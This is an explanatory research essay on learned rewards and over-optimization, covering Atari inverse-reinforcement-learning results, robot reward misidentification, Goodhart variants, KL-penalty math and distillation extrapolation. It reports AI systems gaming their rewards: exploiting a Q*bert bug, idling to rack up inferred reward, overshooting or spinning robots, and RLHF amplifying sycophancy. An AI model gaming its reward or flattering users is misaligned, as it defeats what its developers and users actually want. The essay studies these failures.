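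Brown and colleagues report that T-REX came to favor long games with no decisive result. Its policy lost by only 2 points on average, an improvement on the demonstrations. But a reward for long games doesn't favor winning, since a 21–5 victory lasts 26 points and a 21–19 defeat lasts 40. D-REX started with better Pong players, who won by 3.7 points on average, but its policy lost by 9.5.

T-REX scored 0 on Hero, a game in which the player moves through a maze while blowing up walls, destroying enemies and rescuing people. The best demonstration scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues suggest that the game was too complex and the reward extrapolated poorly. They also mapped which parts of the screen influenced the reward, but the screen with the highest reward was hard to interpret. The network may have learned a correlate, or it may have learned nothing useful. I classify the result as a failure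 rather than a caricature because the score was zero and there was no recognizable exaggeration.

Q*bert is harder to judge. The player is chased by a snake called Coily while hopping around a pyramid to change the color of its cubes. T-REX averaged 32,346 points, while the best demonstration scored 800. Its policy had learned to score repeatedly by luring Coily over the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed.

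Agents trained on the real score appear to have found the same trick. In *Back to Basics* (2018), one agent collected some points, stopped trying to complete the level, and repeatedly jumped off the pyramid so that an enemy would follow. According to that paper, killing the enemy earned enough points to win back the lost life. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) calls the trick a known bug and says that the game does not count the jump as a lost life and that the agent can keep going until the 100,000-frame limit.

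T-REX improved on its best demonstration by a factor of 40 if the true reward is the game score, but the policy may have become worse at the task if the demonstrator was trying to clear levels. The official score rewards the same trick, so the inferred reward is not solely responsible. The demonstrations contained no such habit to exaggerate, so the result is not a caricature.

However, the score is poor evidence that T-REX had inferred the demonstrator's intentions. Its learned reward only loosely matched the true score on Q*bert. In the D-REX experiments, a policy rewarded only for staying alive scored 17,074, 20 times the best demonstration's score there. A trick that a player can repeat indefinitely helps the player survive as well as score.

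### A policy that does nothing

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown, Coleman and colleagues directly tested whether survival alone could earn a high inferred reward. Their method, Bayesian REX, keeps many possible rewards instead of one. A network first learns 64 features of the screen, and each possible reward is a list of 64 weights, one for each feature. The program then draws 200,000 such lists, and the better a list explains the ranked demonstrations, the more often the program draws it.

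The program evaluates a policy by computing its total under every sampled reward. The mean of these totals is the ordinary prediction, and the 5th percentile is a pessimistic estimate, because only 5% of the sampled rewards give the policy a lower total.

The researchers applied this to Beam Rider, a shooting game, using four policies saved at successive stages of training on the real score. The predictions ranked all four correctly, but the better policies also played longer games. The researchers therefore added a policy that never acts, which in Beam Rider survives until the game emulator reaches its time limit. The table gives the results, with the mean reward per step worked out from the totals.

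| Policy | True score | Steps survived | Mean predicted return | Mean reward per step | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 481 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 0.0125 | 7.9 |
| B | 703 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 0.0161 | 11.9 |
| C | 1,829 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 0.0190 | 24.9 |
| D | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 0.0194 | 31.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | 0.0010 | −1,557.1 |

The idle policy scored no points but had the highest mean predicted return. Its reward per step was about 1/19 of that of policy D, the best real player, but it lasted about 34 times as long, so its total was about 1.8 times as large. At this rate, the idle policy's total passes policy D's after roughly 56,000 steps.

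The inferred reward was therefore correct in assigning an idle moment much less value than a moment of good play, but wrong in setting that value slightly above zero. The error is tiny at any single step and decides the comparison only because the idle player accumulates so many steps.

The problem was visible in the pessimistic estimate for the idle policy, which was −1,557. Some of the sampled rewards made idleness slightly bad instead of slightly good, and this disagreement also accumulated over almost 100,000 steps, so the estimate averages only −0.016 per step. Someone who chose policies by their pessimistic estimates would have rejected the idle one.

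The same safeguard failed in Breakout. A policy trained on the single most probable reward scored 401, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but its pessimistic estimate was −370. An idle policy that never released the ball scored 0 but had a pessimistic estimate of 1.0, slightly above that of the weakest partly trained player. Brown and colleagues suggest that the successful policy looked risky because no demonstration had reached the upper layers of bricks. The ranking therefore left open the possibility that a player should hit only the lower ones.

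The researchers then added one recording of each policy, ranking the successful one above all the original demonstrations and the idle one below them. These two rankings corrected the error. After the program recomputed its rewards, the pessimistic estimates were 289 for the successful policy and −13.5 for the idle one. Without the added rankings, the estimate could show that a policy differed greatly from the demonstrations, but not whether it was better or worse.

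Bayesian REX ranked games of equal length more accurately. The researchers recorded people playing Beam Rider for 1,000 steps in different ways. A good player received a mean predicted return of 12.4. A player who moved and fired convincingly but tried not to hit anything received 8.4, and one who sought out enemy bullets without shooting received 6.6. This order is correct, so the learned reward reflected more than how busy the play looked. But the worst player still received more than half the good player's return, and at the same rate would have exceeded it by playing twice as long.

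### Evidence that the reward contains more than survival

In the previous section's comparison, D-REX beat the stay-alive policy in every game except Pong, often by a wide margin, which is evidence that these methods learn more than survival. D-REX scored 1,123 against 624 on Space Invaders and 95 against 69 on Breakout. On Pong, it lost by 9.5 points on average, while the stay-alive policy lost by 5.3.

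Brown and colleagues ran this comparison to check whether a bonus built into their training procedure explained the results. Before reinforcement learning, they pass the inferred reward through a sigmoid, which turns every value into a number between 0 and 1. Each extra step therefore adds to the total, however badly the agent plays.

The comparison shows that the inferred reward contains useful information besides survival, but the survival bonus could still matter. On Beam Rider, staying alive was enough to reach 77% of D-REX's score. D-REX's training data also included do-nothing recordings, which provided evidence against idleness. Bayesian REX used the T-REX demonstrations, which included no such recordings.

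Maps of the screen also suggest that D-REX learned something about the games. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the inferred reward dropped sharply just before an enemy hit it. Avoiding collisions helps a player survive, but a reward that drops before a collision depends on what is happening in the game, unlike a fixed bonus per step.

### Accurate comparisons, failed policies

The cause of a failure in a video game is somewhat uncertain, because the network learns its own features from images. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used simulated robots with named features and a known formula for the true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring food on a spoon to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it must scratch a particular spot on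 a person's arm.

For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward. They then replaced a share of its actions with random ones, at six levels from none to all, and recorded 324 attempts. They paired every attempt with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and used the true reward to label each one without error. The reward model's inputs included everything needed to determine the true reward, along with other measurements such as joint angles. The researchers tested the model on 1,770 comparisons among 60 new recordings and then trained policies on the learned reward.

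| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward earned by the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that in every task, the policy that failed more often earned the higher learned reward. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the fault was in the reward itself.

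High accuracy did not reveal the error because the new recordings came from the same process as the old ones, so a correlation that misled the model during training also held during the test. The large number of comparisons does not mean a wide range of behavior either, since all 52,326 came from the same 324 attempts. Increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326, by adding recordings of the same kind, raised success from 6% to 60% on Feeding but only from 0% to 1% on Itch Scratching.

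The failure in Feeding involved a feature that really did matter. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, which is smallest when the spoon reaches the mouth. But most recorded attempts approached from the front, so the reward model learned to use signed distance, which has a direction as well as a size. Suppose positions in front of the mouth are positive and positions behind it are negative:

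| Position of spoon | True reward for distance | Reward for reducing signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | +10 |

The two rewards match on every approach from the front. The learned reward keeps rising past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head and even behind it. A few recordings of a spoon going too far could have shown the difference, but few attempts went past the mouth.

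In Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun. The reward model had correctly rated recordings of a folded arm below recordings of a successful reach. But fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The spinning arm moved much faster than anything in those data.

Tien and colleagues simulated a somewhat random judge who mislabeled just under 3% of the comparisons. Reward models trained on these labels were at least as accurate on held-out comparisons as models trained without errors, but they led to much worse policies. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

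### Removing the correlates

If designers know which features are irrelevant, they can withhold them from the reward model. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort the arm uses. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates, the policy performed much better. The more of these features they left in, the worse the policy did.

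The same remedy did not help in Feeding, because the misleading feature was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, and removing it would also have removed the goal. Hiding relevant features can cause a different failure. In one version of Feeding, a reward learned from all the relevant features produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers hid the information about the food, success fell to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way.

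Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with correct labels and no irrelevant features. A scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement across the skin and limited force, all at the same time. The reward model had the measurements it needed to recognize this combination but did not learn it. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single feature indicating whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the model had instead learned simpler correlations involving only a few variables.

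Reward learning can still capture simpler goals. In HalfCheetah, the simulated runner on which T-REX succeeded, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, and the reward model receives that speed as an input. Under the reward learned from 7,140 comparisons, the policy trained on the true reward scored about the same as the policy trained on the learned reward. With 52,326 comparisons, the policy trained on the true reward scored clearly higher. The policy trained on the learned reward still performed poorly, but Tien and colleagues attribute this mainly to reinforcement learning.

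Another approach is to ask people, for each comparison, why they preferred one attempt to the other. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) introduces ReCouPLe, which uses these reasons to identify what mattered in the recording. Its reward models confused causes with correlates significantly less than models trained by existing methods. In Feeding, a reason such as "the spoon came closer to the mouth" would help rule out joint angles. But if the spoon approached from the front in every recording, that reason would fit signed distance as well as true distance.

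## Why harder optimization turns a small bias into exaggeration

A surface trait with a small weight in an inferred reward can still dominate a policy's behavior. In the WebGPT comparisons, for example, longer answers had a reward advantage of only about 0.23. The effect of that advantage depends on how heavily training weights the inferred reward relative to the KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

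Training with a KL penalty tries to find the policy π that maximizes

λ × (average inferred reward) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and the scaling factor λ sets how strongly the reward counts. Many papers put the weight on the penalty instead and call it β, which equals 1/λ. One policy is the best possible:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(λR̂(y)) / Z

For each answer y, this formula multiplies the reference model's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the inferred reward R̂(y). Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If π* denotes the resulting policy, rearranging the objective gives log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no policy does better than π*.

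Suppose a reference model writes long and short answers equally often, and the reward depends only on length, with long answers scoring 0.23 higher. When λ is 1, the best policy writes long answers 55.7% of the time, which is how often people preferred them in the WebGPT comparisons. The share rises to 76% when λ is 5, 91% when λ is 10, and 99% when λ is 20.

Some researchers use larger values still. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a β of 0.02, equivalent to a λ of 50. A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ. Real training also only approximates the formula, since it runs for a limited time and adjusts a network that cannot represent every possible policy.

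### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose each answer has two traits, substance q and length ℓ, both measured from the reference model's average. Under the reference model they vary independently and follow normal distributions, with a variance of 0.1 for substance and 1 for length. Substance varies less because writing better is hard, while writing longer is easy. The true value of an answer is

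V = q + 0.3ℓ − ½ℓ²

Extra length helps up to ℓ = 0.3. Beyond that point each addition does harm, and at 0.6 the whole benefit is gone.

Suppose also that the reward model can learn only a weighted sum of the two traits. Apart from a constant, which makes no difference, the best fit to the reference model's answers is

R̂ = q + 0.3ℓ

The squared term has no influence on these weights because it lowers the value of very short and very long answers equally.

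With normal distributions and a linear reward, optimization shifts the average of each trait and leaves its spread unchanged. The shift is λ times the trait's weight times its variance, which gives 0.1λ for substance and 0.3λ for length. The average inferred reward therefore rises by

0.1λ + 0.3 × 0.3λ = 0.19λ

and the average true value changes by

0.19λ − ½(0.3λ)² = 0.19λ − 0.045λ²

The table treats the policy with λ = 1 as the demonstrator, much as a λ of 1 reproduces the teacher in distillation.

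| λ | Rise in substance | Rise in length | Rise in inferred reward | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (demonstrator) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.19 | +0.145 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.38 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.76 | +0.04 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.14 | −0.48 |

True value peaks near λ = 2.1. It falls below the demonstrator's level when λ passes 3.2, and below the reference model's when λ passes 4.2. The inferred reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who tracked only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

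At λ = 6, the policy differs from the reference model in the same ways as the demonstrator, but six times as much. This is Brennan's rule for drawing caricatures, with the reference model as the average face and k equal to 5. The policy's answers have more substance than the demonstrator's, but their excess length harms them more than the extra substance helps.

### Easy traits move furthest

Length has less than a third as much weight as substance in the inferred reward, but optimization shifts it three times as far because its variance is ten times as large. So a weak preference for something easy to change can alter a policy more than a strong preference for something hard to change.

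Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this rule. When λ is small, the average change in any trait g is approximately

λ × Cov(g, R̂)

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly the trait and the inferred reward rise and fall together across the reference model's answers. In the worked example, it equals the trait's weight times its variance. The general rule also covers correlated traits. If headings had no weight in the reward but usually appeared in long answers, rewarding length would produce more headings too.

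Suppose a trait is either present or absent, and the reference model shows it in a fraction p of its answers. The trait's covariance with reward is then p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a trait that appears in half of all answers and about 0.01 for one that appears in 1% of them, so mild optimization has little effect on traits the reference model almost never shows.

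Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took a set of questions that each included a mistaken suggestion from the user, and for each question they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest inferred reward. A larger n means harder optimization. As n grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favored it and less common on the others.

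This confirms the predicted direction of change, but the rule is less reliable under strong optimization. Shapira and colleagues point out that even if agreeing answers score lower on average, a few with extremely high scores can reverse the direction as λ grows.

### Right about the examples, wrong beyond them

In the worked example, the inferred reward is accurate for small changes to the reference model. Averaged over the reference model's answers, a little extra length has a true benefit of 0.3 per unit, which matches the inferred reward. But the true benefit per unit is 0.3 minus the policy's average length, so it falls to zero for the demonstrator and −0.9 at λ = 4, while the inferred reward still adds 0.3 per unit.

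A more flexible reward model could learn the squared term here, because the reference model writes some answers that are far too long. More flexibility would not help if the examples stopped before the turning point. The feeding robot in the previous section had this problem, since few of its recorded attempts carried the spoon past the person's mouth. Lamparth and colleagues describe a general gap between measurement and optimization, in which developers measure a reward model's biases on one set of answers, but training then produces a different set, on which the biases may differ.

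Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds, two of which can arise just from selecting for a high score.

The milder of these is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. Suppose an inferred reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that only half of any gain in the inferred reward is then real. If an answer scores 2 points above average, its expected true reward is only 1 point above average. The expected true reward still never falls as the inferred reward rises.

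In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes behavior into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The worked example contains no noise, so all of its loss is of this kind. Manheim and Garrabrant call this version "model insufficiency". A simple formula fits the observed cases, but the terms it leaves out become important as selection moves behavior away from those cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply.

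Regressional error can explain why a policy improves less than its inferred reward suggests, but it would not by itself make the policy worse than its demonstrator. A caricature requires another cause, such as a trait that stops helping past a certain point.

### Over-optimization curves

In the worked example, the same reward produces a policy better than the demonstrator's at λ = 2 and a worse one at λ = 4. Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall, which they call over-optimization, in GPT-3 language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons. They used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's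 score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n sampling: d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. They attribute b mainly to extremal error. As the reward models grew, b shrank smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

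The worked example has the best-of-n form. Its KL divergence is 0.095λ², so the true value changes by about d(0.62 − 0.47d). A linear gain minus a quadratic loss is therefore enough to produce such a curve, although real reward models may produce it in other ways.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty prevents the decline. The penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it, so the effect was like ending training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. The result fits the worked example, where λ determines how far the policy moves but does not change the balance between substance and length.

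A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence. The amount of optimization that a given divergence represents depends on the method. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling did before reaching its peak gold score.

The experiment's main weakness is its gold model. If people mistakenly prefer long answers, a gold model trained on their choices will score long answers too highly, and the experiment uses those scores as the true reward. The curves measure only how far the smaller models depart from the gold model, so they leave out any errors in the human judgments it was trained on.

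### What later work confirmed and changed

The rise and fall has also appeared in settings Gao and colleagues did not study. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper again used a stand-in for the true reward, in this case the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. Smaller models and models allowed less KL divergence extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

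Mathematics problems don't need a stand-in, because an answer is either correct or incorrect. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports best-of-n results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using several reward models. Accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. This is stronger evidence than a declining gold score, because a judge's taste could not have produced it.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers, including best-of-n sampling. This cannot hold for every imperfect reward, because the true reward keeps rising when the error is independent normal noise. But a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

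*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes over-optimization mainly to errors among the highest-scoring answers, where a reward model cannot tell excellent answers from merely great ones. This helps explain why the reward model in the feeding task could be so accurate on new comparisons and still produce a poor policy, since accuracy weights all comparisons equally while optimization concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

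The biggest addition concerns the amount of data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but they found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. If K is too small, the policy leaves some of the available improvement unused. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons no longer contain enough information to guide the policy further, and additional movement risks over-optimization.

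Logarithms grow slowly, so collecting more data is not a promising way to make strong extrapolation safe. Raising M from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range Aouad and colleagues tested, multiplies the data by 500 but only about doubles log M and raises its square root by 40%.

In the main experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled the comparisons and a much smaller reward model learned from them. The best gold score at each data size closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 99.2% of the variation. A curve based on log M itself explained 99.0%, so this experiment barely separates the two. A curve based on the square root of M explained only 80.3%. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the data, whereas real reward models generalize. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and did not test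 reinforcement learning or human judges.

A related theorem supports moderate extrapolation in principle. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the same objective as above, with λ as the optimization pressure. It proves that under certain conditions, fully optimizing a reward that contains too little information about what people want leads to catastrophe. The paper sets the threshold for catastrophe between the result of optimizing a reward unrelated to what people want and the result of the best policy chosen without any information. Yet even a very small amount of information allows some reward and some value of λ to beat that uninformed policy, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' Law. The theorem guarantees that a useful setting exists but gives no way to find it. Likewise, λ = 2.1 can be identified in the worked example only because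 the true value is known.

### When a small KL divergence is no protection

In the worked example, a developer could avoid harm by keeping the policy close to the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this precaution can fail if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

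Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference model, which then produces answers with errors above 1,000 once in a million times. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time adds at least 10 to the average inferred reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Producing answers with errors above 100,000 just 0.01% of the time also adds at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.001. By using ever rarer answers, a policy can raise the average inferred reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence close to zero.

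If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, both changes would require a divergence of about 10, so the penalty would work as intended.

The heavy-tailed policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, so its true value does not improve, however high its inferred reward climbs. It doesn't look much like a caricature, because nearly all its answers are ordinary and a few are absurd. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly proves that the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimization is useless for the true goal or harmful to it.

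Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models for heavy tails. The scores mostly appeared light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text with unusually high scores. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding more than 13 to the KL divergence, so the loophole was not worth exploiting in these models. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) offers a possible safeguard for other models. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between policies, and proves that this prevents unlimited growth in the inferred reward for a broad class of tails.

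Light-tailed error alone does not make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, though they allow that weaker conditions might be enough. The error in the worked example, ½ℓ², is light-tailed. But the error and true value both depend on length, so they are not independent and the guarantee does not apply. True value eventually falls without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true value either.

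### Rewards that treat means as ends

Ease of change takes a different form in tasks that unfold over time, where an agent can collect the same small reward repeatedly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that give credit for steps toward a goal as well as for the goal itself. Their example task has three states: a starting state with zero reward, an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal state with a large positive reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the start and must wait a long time before it can try again.

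Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each round trip takes 1,000 steps, so an agent that keeps reaching the goal earns about 0.1 per step. If the inferred reward mistakenly gives the intermediate state a value of 5, an agent that stays there collects 5 per step. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result in this task. The mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the goal's, but the agent can collect it at every step. The idle Beam Rider policy in the previous section accumulated reward in a similar way, from an even smaller error at each step.

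Ordinary reward learning can produce this mistake. When people compare two short clips, they may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, even if neither contains any success. The standard method assumes they judge only what happened within the clips, so it treats a promising position as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward can equal the expected future reward of each state, plus a constant. T-REX risks a similar error because it labels each clip by the result of the whole game.

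The 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues include an example. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed at the top indefinitely instead of finishing the level. This is a caricature of good play by the definition used here, because climbing the ladder distinguishes good players from poor ones, and the agent took this behavior to an extreme without getting any closer to the key.

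According to Marklund and colleagues, a task is vulnerable when the agent cannot often return to the real goal but can easily return to a promising state that is worth little in itself. Their theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state task, and they leave a general version to future work. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on comparisons of human therapists' transcripts. Human therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually lengthen the time. The AI might learn to reward the one-minute exercise and repeat it forever, because a cured patient would no longer need it.

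## Scaling up the difference between a trained model and its starting point

Developers can also derive a reward by comparing a trained model with the model it started as. The difference between their probabilities shows what the training favored, and using this difference as a reward can push a model further in the same direction.

### The implicit reward

Taking logarithms in the previous section's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, then rearranging, gives

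log π(y) − log π_ref(y) = λR̂(y) − log Z

The left side is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, which researchers call the implicit reward. It matches the original reward except for its scale and a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Anyone with access to both models can calculate the implicit reward without seeing the original one. If the trained model is eight times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, the implicit reward is log 8, or about 2.1. If it is half as likely, the implicit reward is about −0.7. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token also has an implicit reward.

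The rearrangement assumes that training included a KL penalty and found the best policy. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a training method on the implicit reward, but the reward came from models they had trained without a KL penalty. In that case, the log-ratio reflects everything that training changed, including any habit that happened to accompany correct answers.

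### Grading a student on its own answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the older form, the student clones text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades each token:

grade = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

A token's grade is positive when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and training then makes the student more likely to write it. The average grade is the negative KL divergence between student and teacher, so, as with cloning, the objective is highest when the student matches the teacher.

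Yang and colleagues found a way past the ceiling by adding and subtracting the log-probability under a reference model:

log π_teacher − log π = (log π_teacher − log π_ref) − (log π − log π_ref)

The first bracket is the teacher's implicit reward, and the second averages out to a KL penalty that holds the student near the reference model. On-policy distillation is therefore already a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward and the penalty have equal weight. Multiplying the reward by λ changes that balance. The best policy then satisfies

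log π = log π_teacher + (λ − 1)(log π_teacher − log π_ref)

apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ at 0 the student stays at the reference model, and with λ at 1 it reproduces the teacher. Values in between give a blend, and values above 1 carry the student past the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this last case reward extrapolation and the method ExOPD.

The formula is Brennan's caricature rule applied to log-probabilities, with the teacher as the face, the reference model as the average face, and k equal to λ − 1. It multiplies every difference by the same factor, whether or not that difference made the teacher better.

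Stretching log-probabilities equally has very unequal effects on the probabilities. The table applies the formula to two invented words. Training doubled the frequency of the first word, from 20% to 40%. It made the second word a thousand times as common, though the teacher still uses it only 1% of the time.

| λ | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 20% | 0.001% |
| 1 (teacher) | 40% | 1% |
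| 1.25 | 46% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 64% | 91% |

A quirk that is barely noticeable in the teacher can dominate the student's writing by λ = 2, while an ordinary preference grows only moderately.

### Passing the teacher

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy as a mathematics teacher on 57,000 problems and another as a programming teacher on 25,000 tasks, rewarding only correct solutions. They then used the original model as both the student and the reference model, and distilled each teacher into it with λ values up to 1.5. The scores below are average percentages of correct answers on four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.

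| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (λ = 0) | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

At 1.25 the student passed its teacher in both subjects. Programs check these answers, so the gain cannot come from a judge preferring a certain style. The researchers also trained the mathematics teacher for another 100 steps to test whether its training had stopped too early. Its score rose only to 46.9, while the student had reached 48.0 after 50 steps of distillation.

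Training the teacher for much longer improved it more than extrapolation improved the student. After 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, the mathematics teacher scored 51.9. Extrapolating from this stronger teacher added only 0.3 points in mathematics, while doing the same with a similarly trained programming teacher added 1.2. The smaller mathematics gain is consistent with the theorem about demonstrators, since a teacher with less room for improvement is harder to surpass.

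As λ increased between 0 and 1, accuracy and answer length rose steadily toward the teacher's. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall, but answers still got longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting the implicit reward by producing tokens with extreme log-ratios, some of which are extreme only because of bias. They also suspect that the implicit reward gives longer answers higher scores. They did not test either explanation directly.

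### Choosing the average face

The choice of reference model doesn't matter at λ = 1, because the reference cancels out of the formula. At any other setting, it determines which differences grow. If the teacher began as a copy of the student, comparing the two shows only what the teacher's training changed. If the teacher is a larger model, the comparison also includes differences in size and earlier training. Similarly, a cartoonist who compared a child's face with the average adult's would exaggerate the features common to children more than those particular to that child.

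Extrapolation can still help when the reference is mismatched. Yang and colleagues distilled a Qwen3 teacher with 30 billion parameters into two smaller students, using each student's starting point as the reference. Setting λ to 1.25 instead of 1 raised the mathematics score from 23.1 to 25.4 for the smaller student and from 42.6 to 45.3 for the larger one. Both students still scored far below the teacher's 59.7.

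In another test, they distilled the 4-billion-parameter teachers into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using either the student's starting point or the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning as the reference. The teacher's earlier version gave better results in both mathematics and programming. This correction requires access to that version, which developers do not always release, and running the larger reference model takes more compute.

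### Later tests

Other researchers soon used ExOPD as a baseline for their own methods. *REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same student model and similar teachers. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested five teacher-student pairs on mathematics, and *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) tested three. The table compares plain distillation with ExOPD at 1.25. The groups used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row. "Base" marks a student that had only been pretrained on general text.

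| Source | Teacher and student | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 4B to 4B, mathematics | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | 4B to 4B, programming | 62.6 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | 4B to 1.7B | 42.9 | 47.1 | 62.0 |
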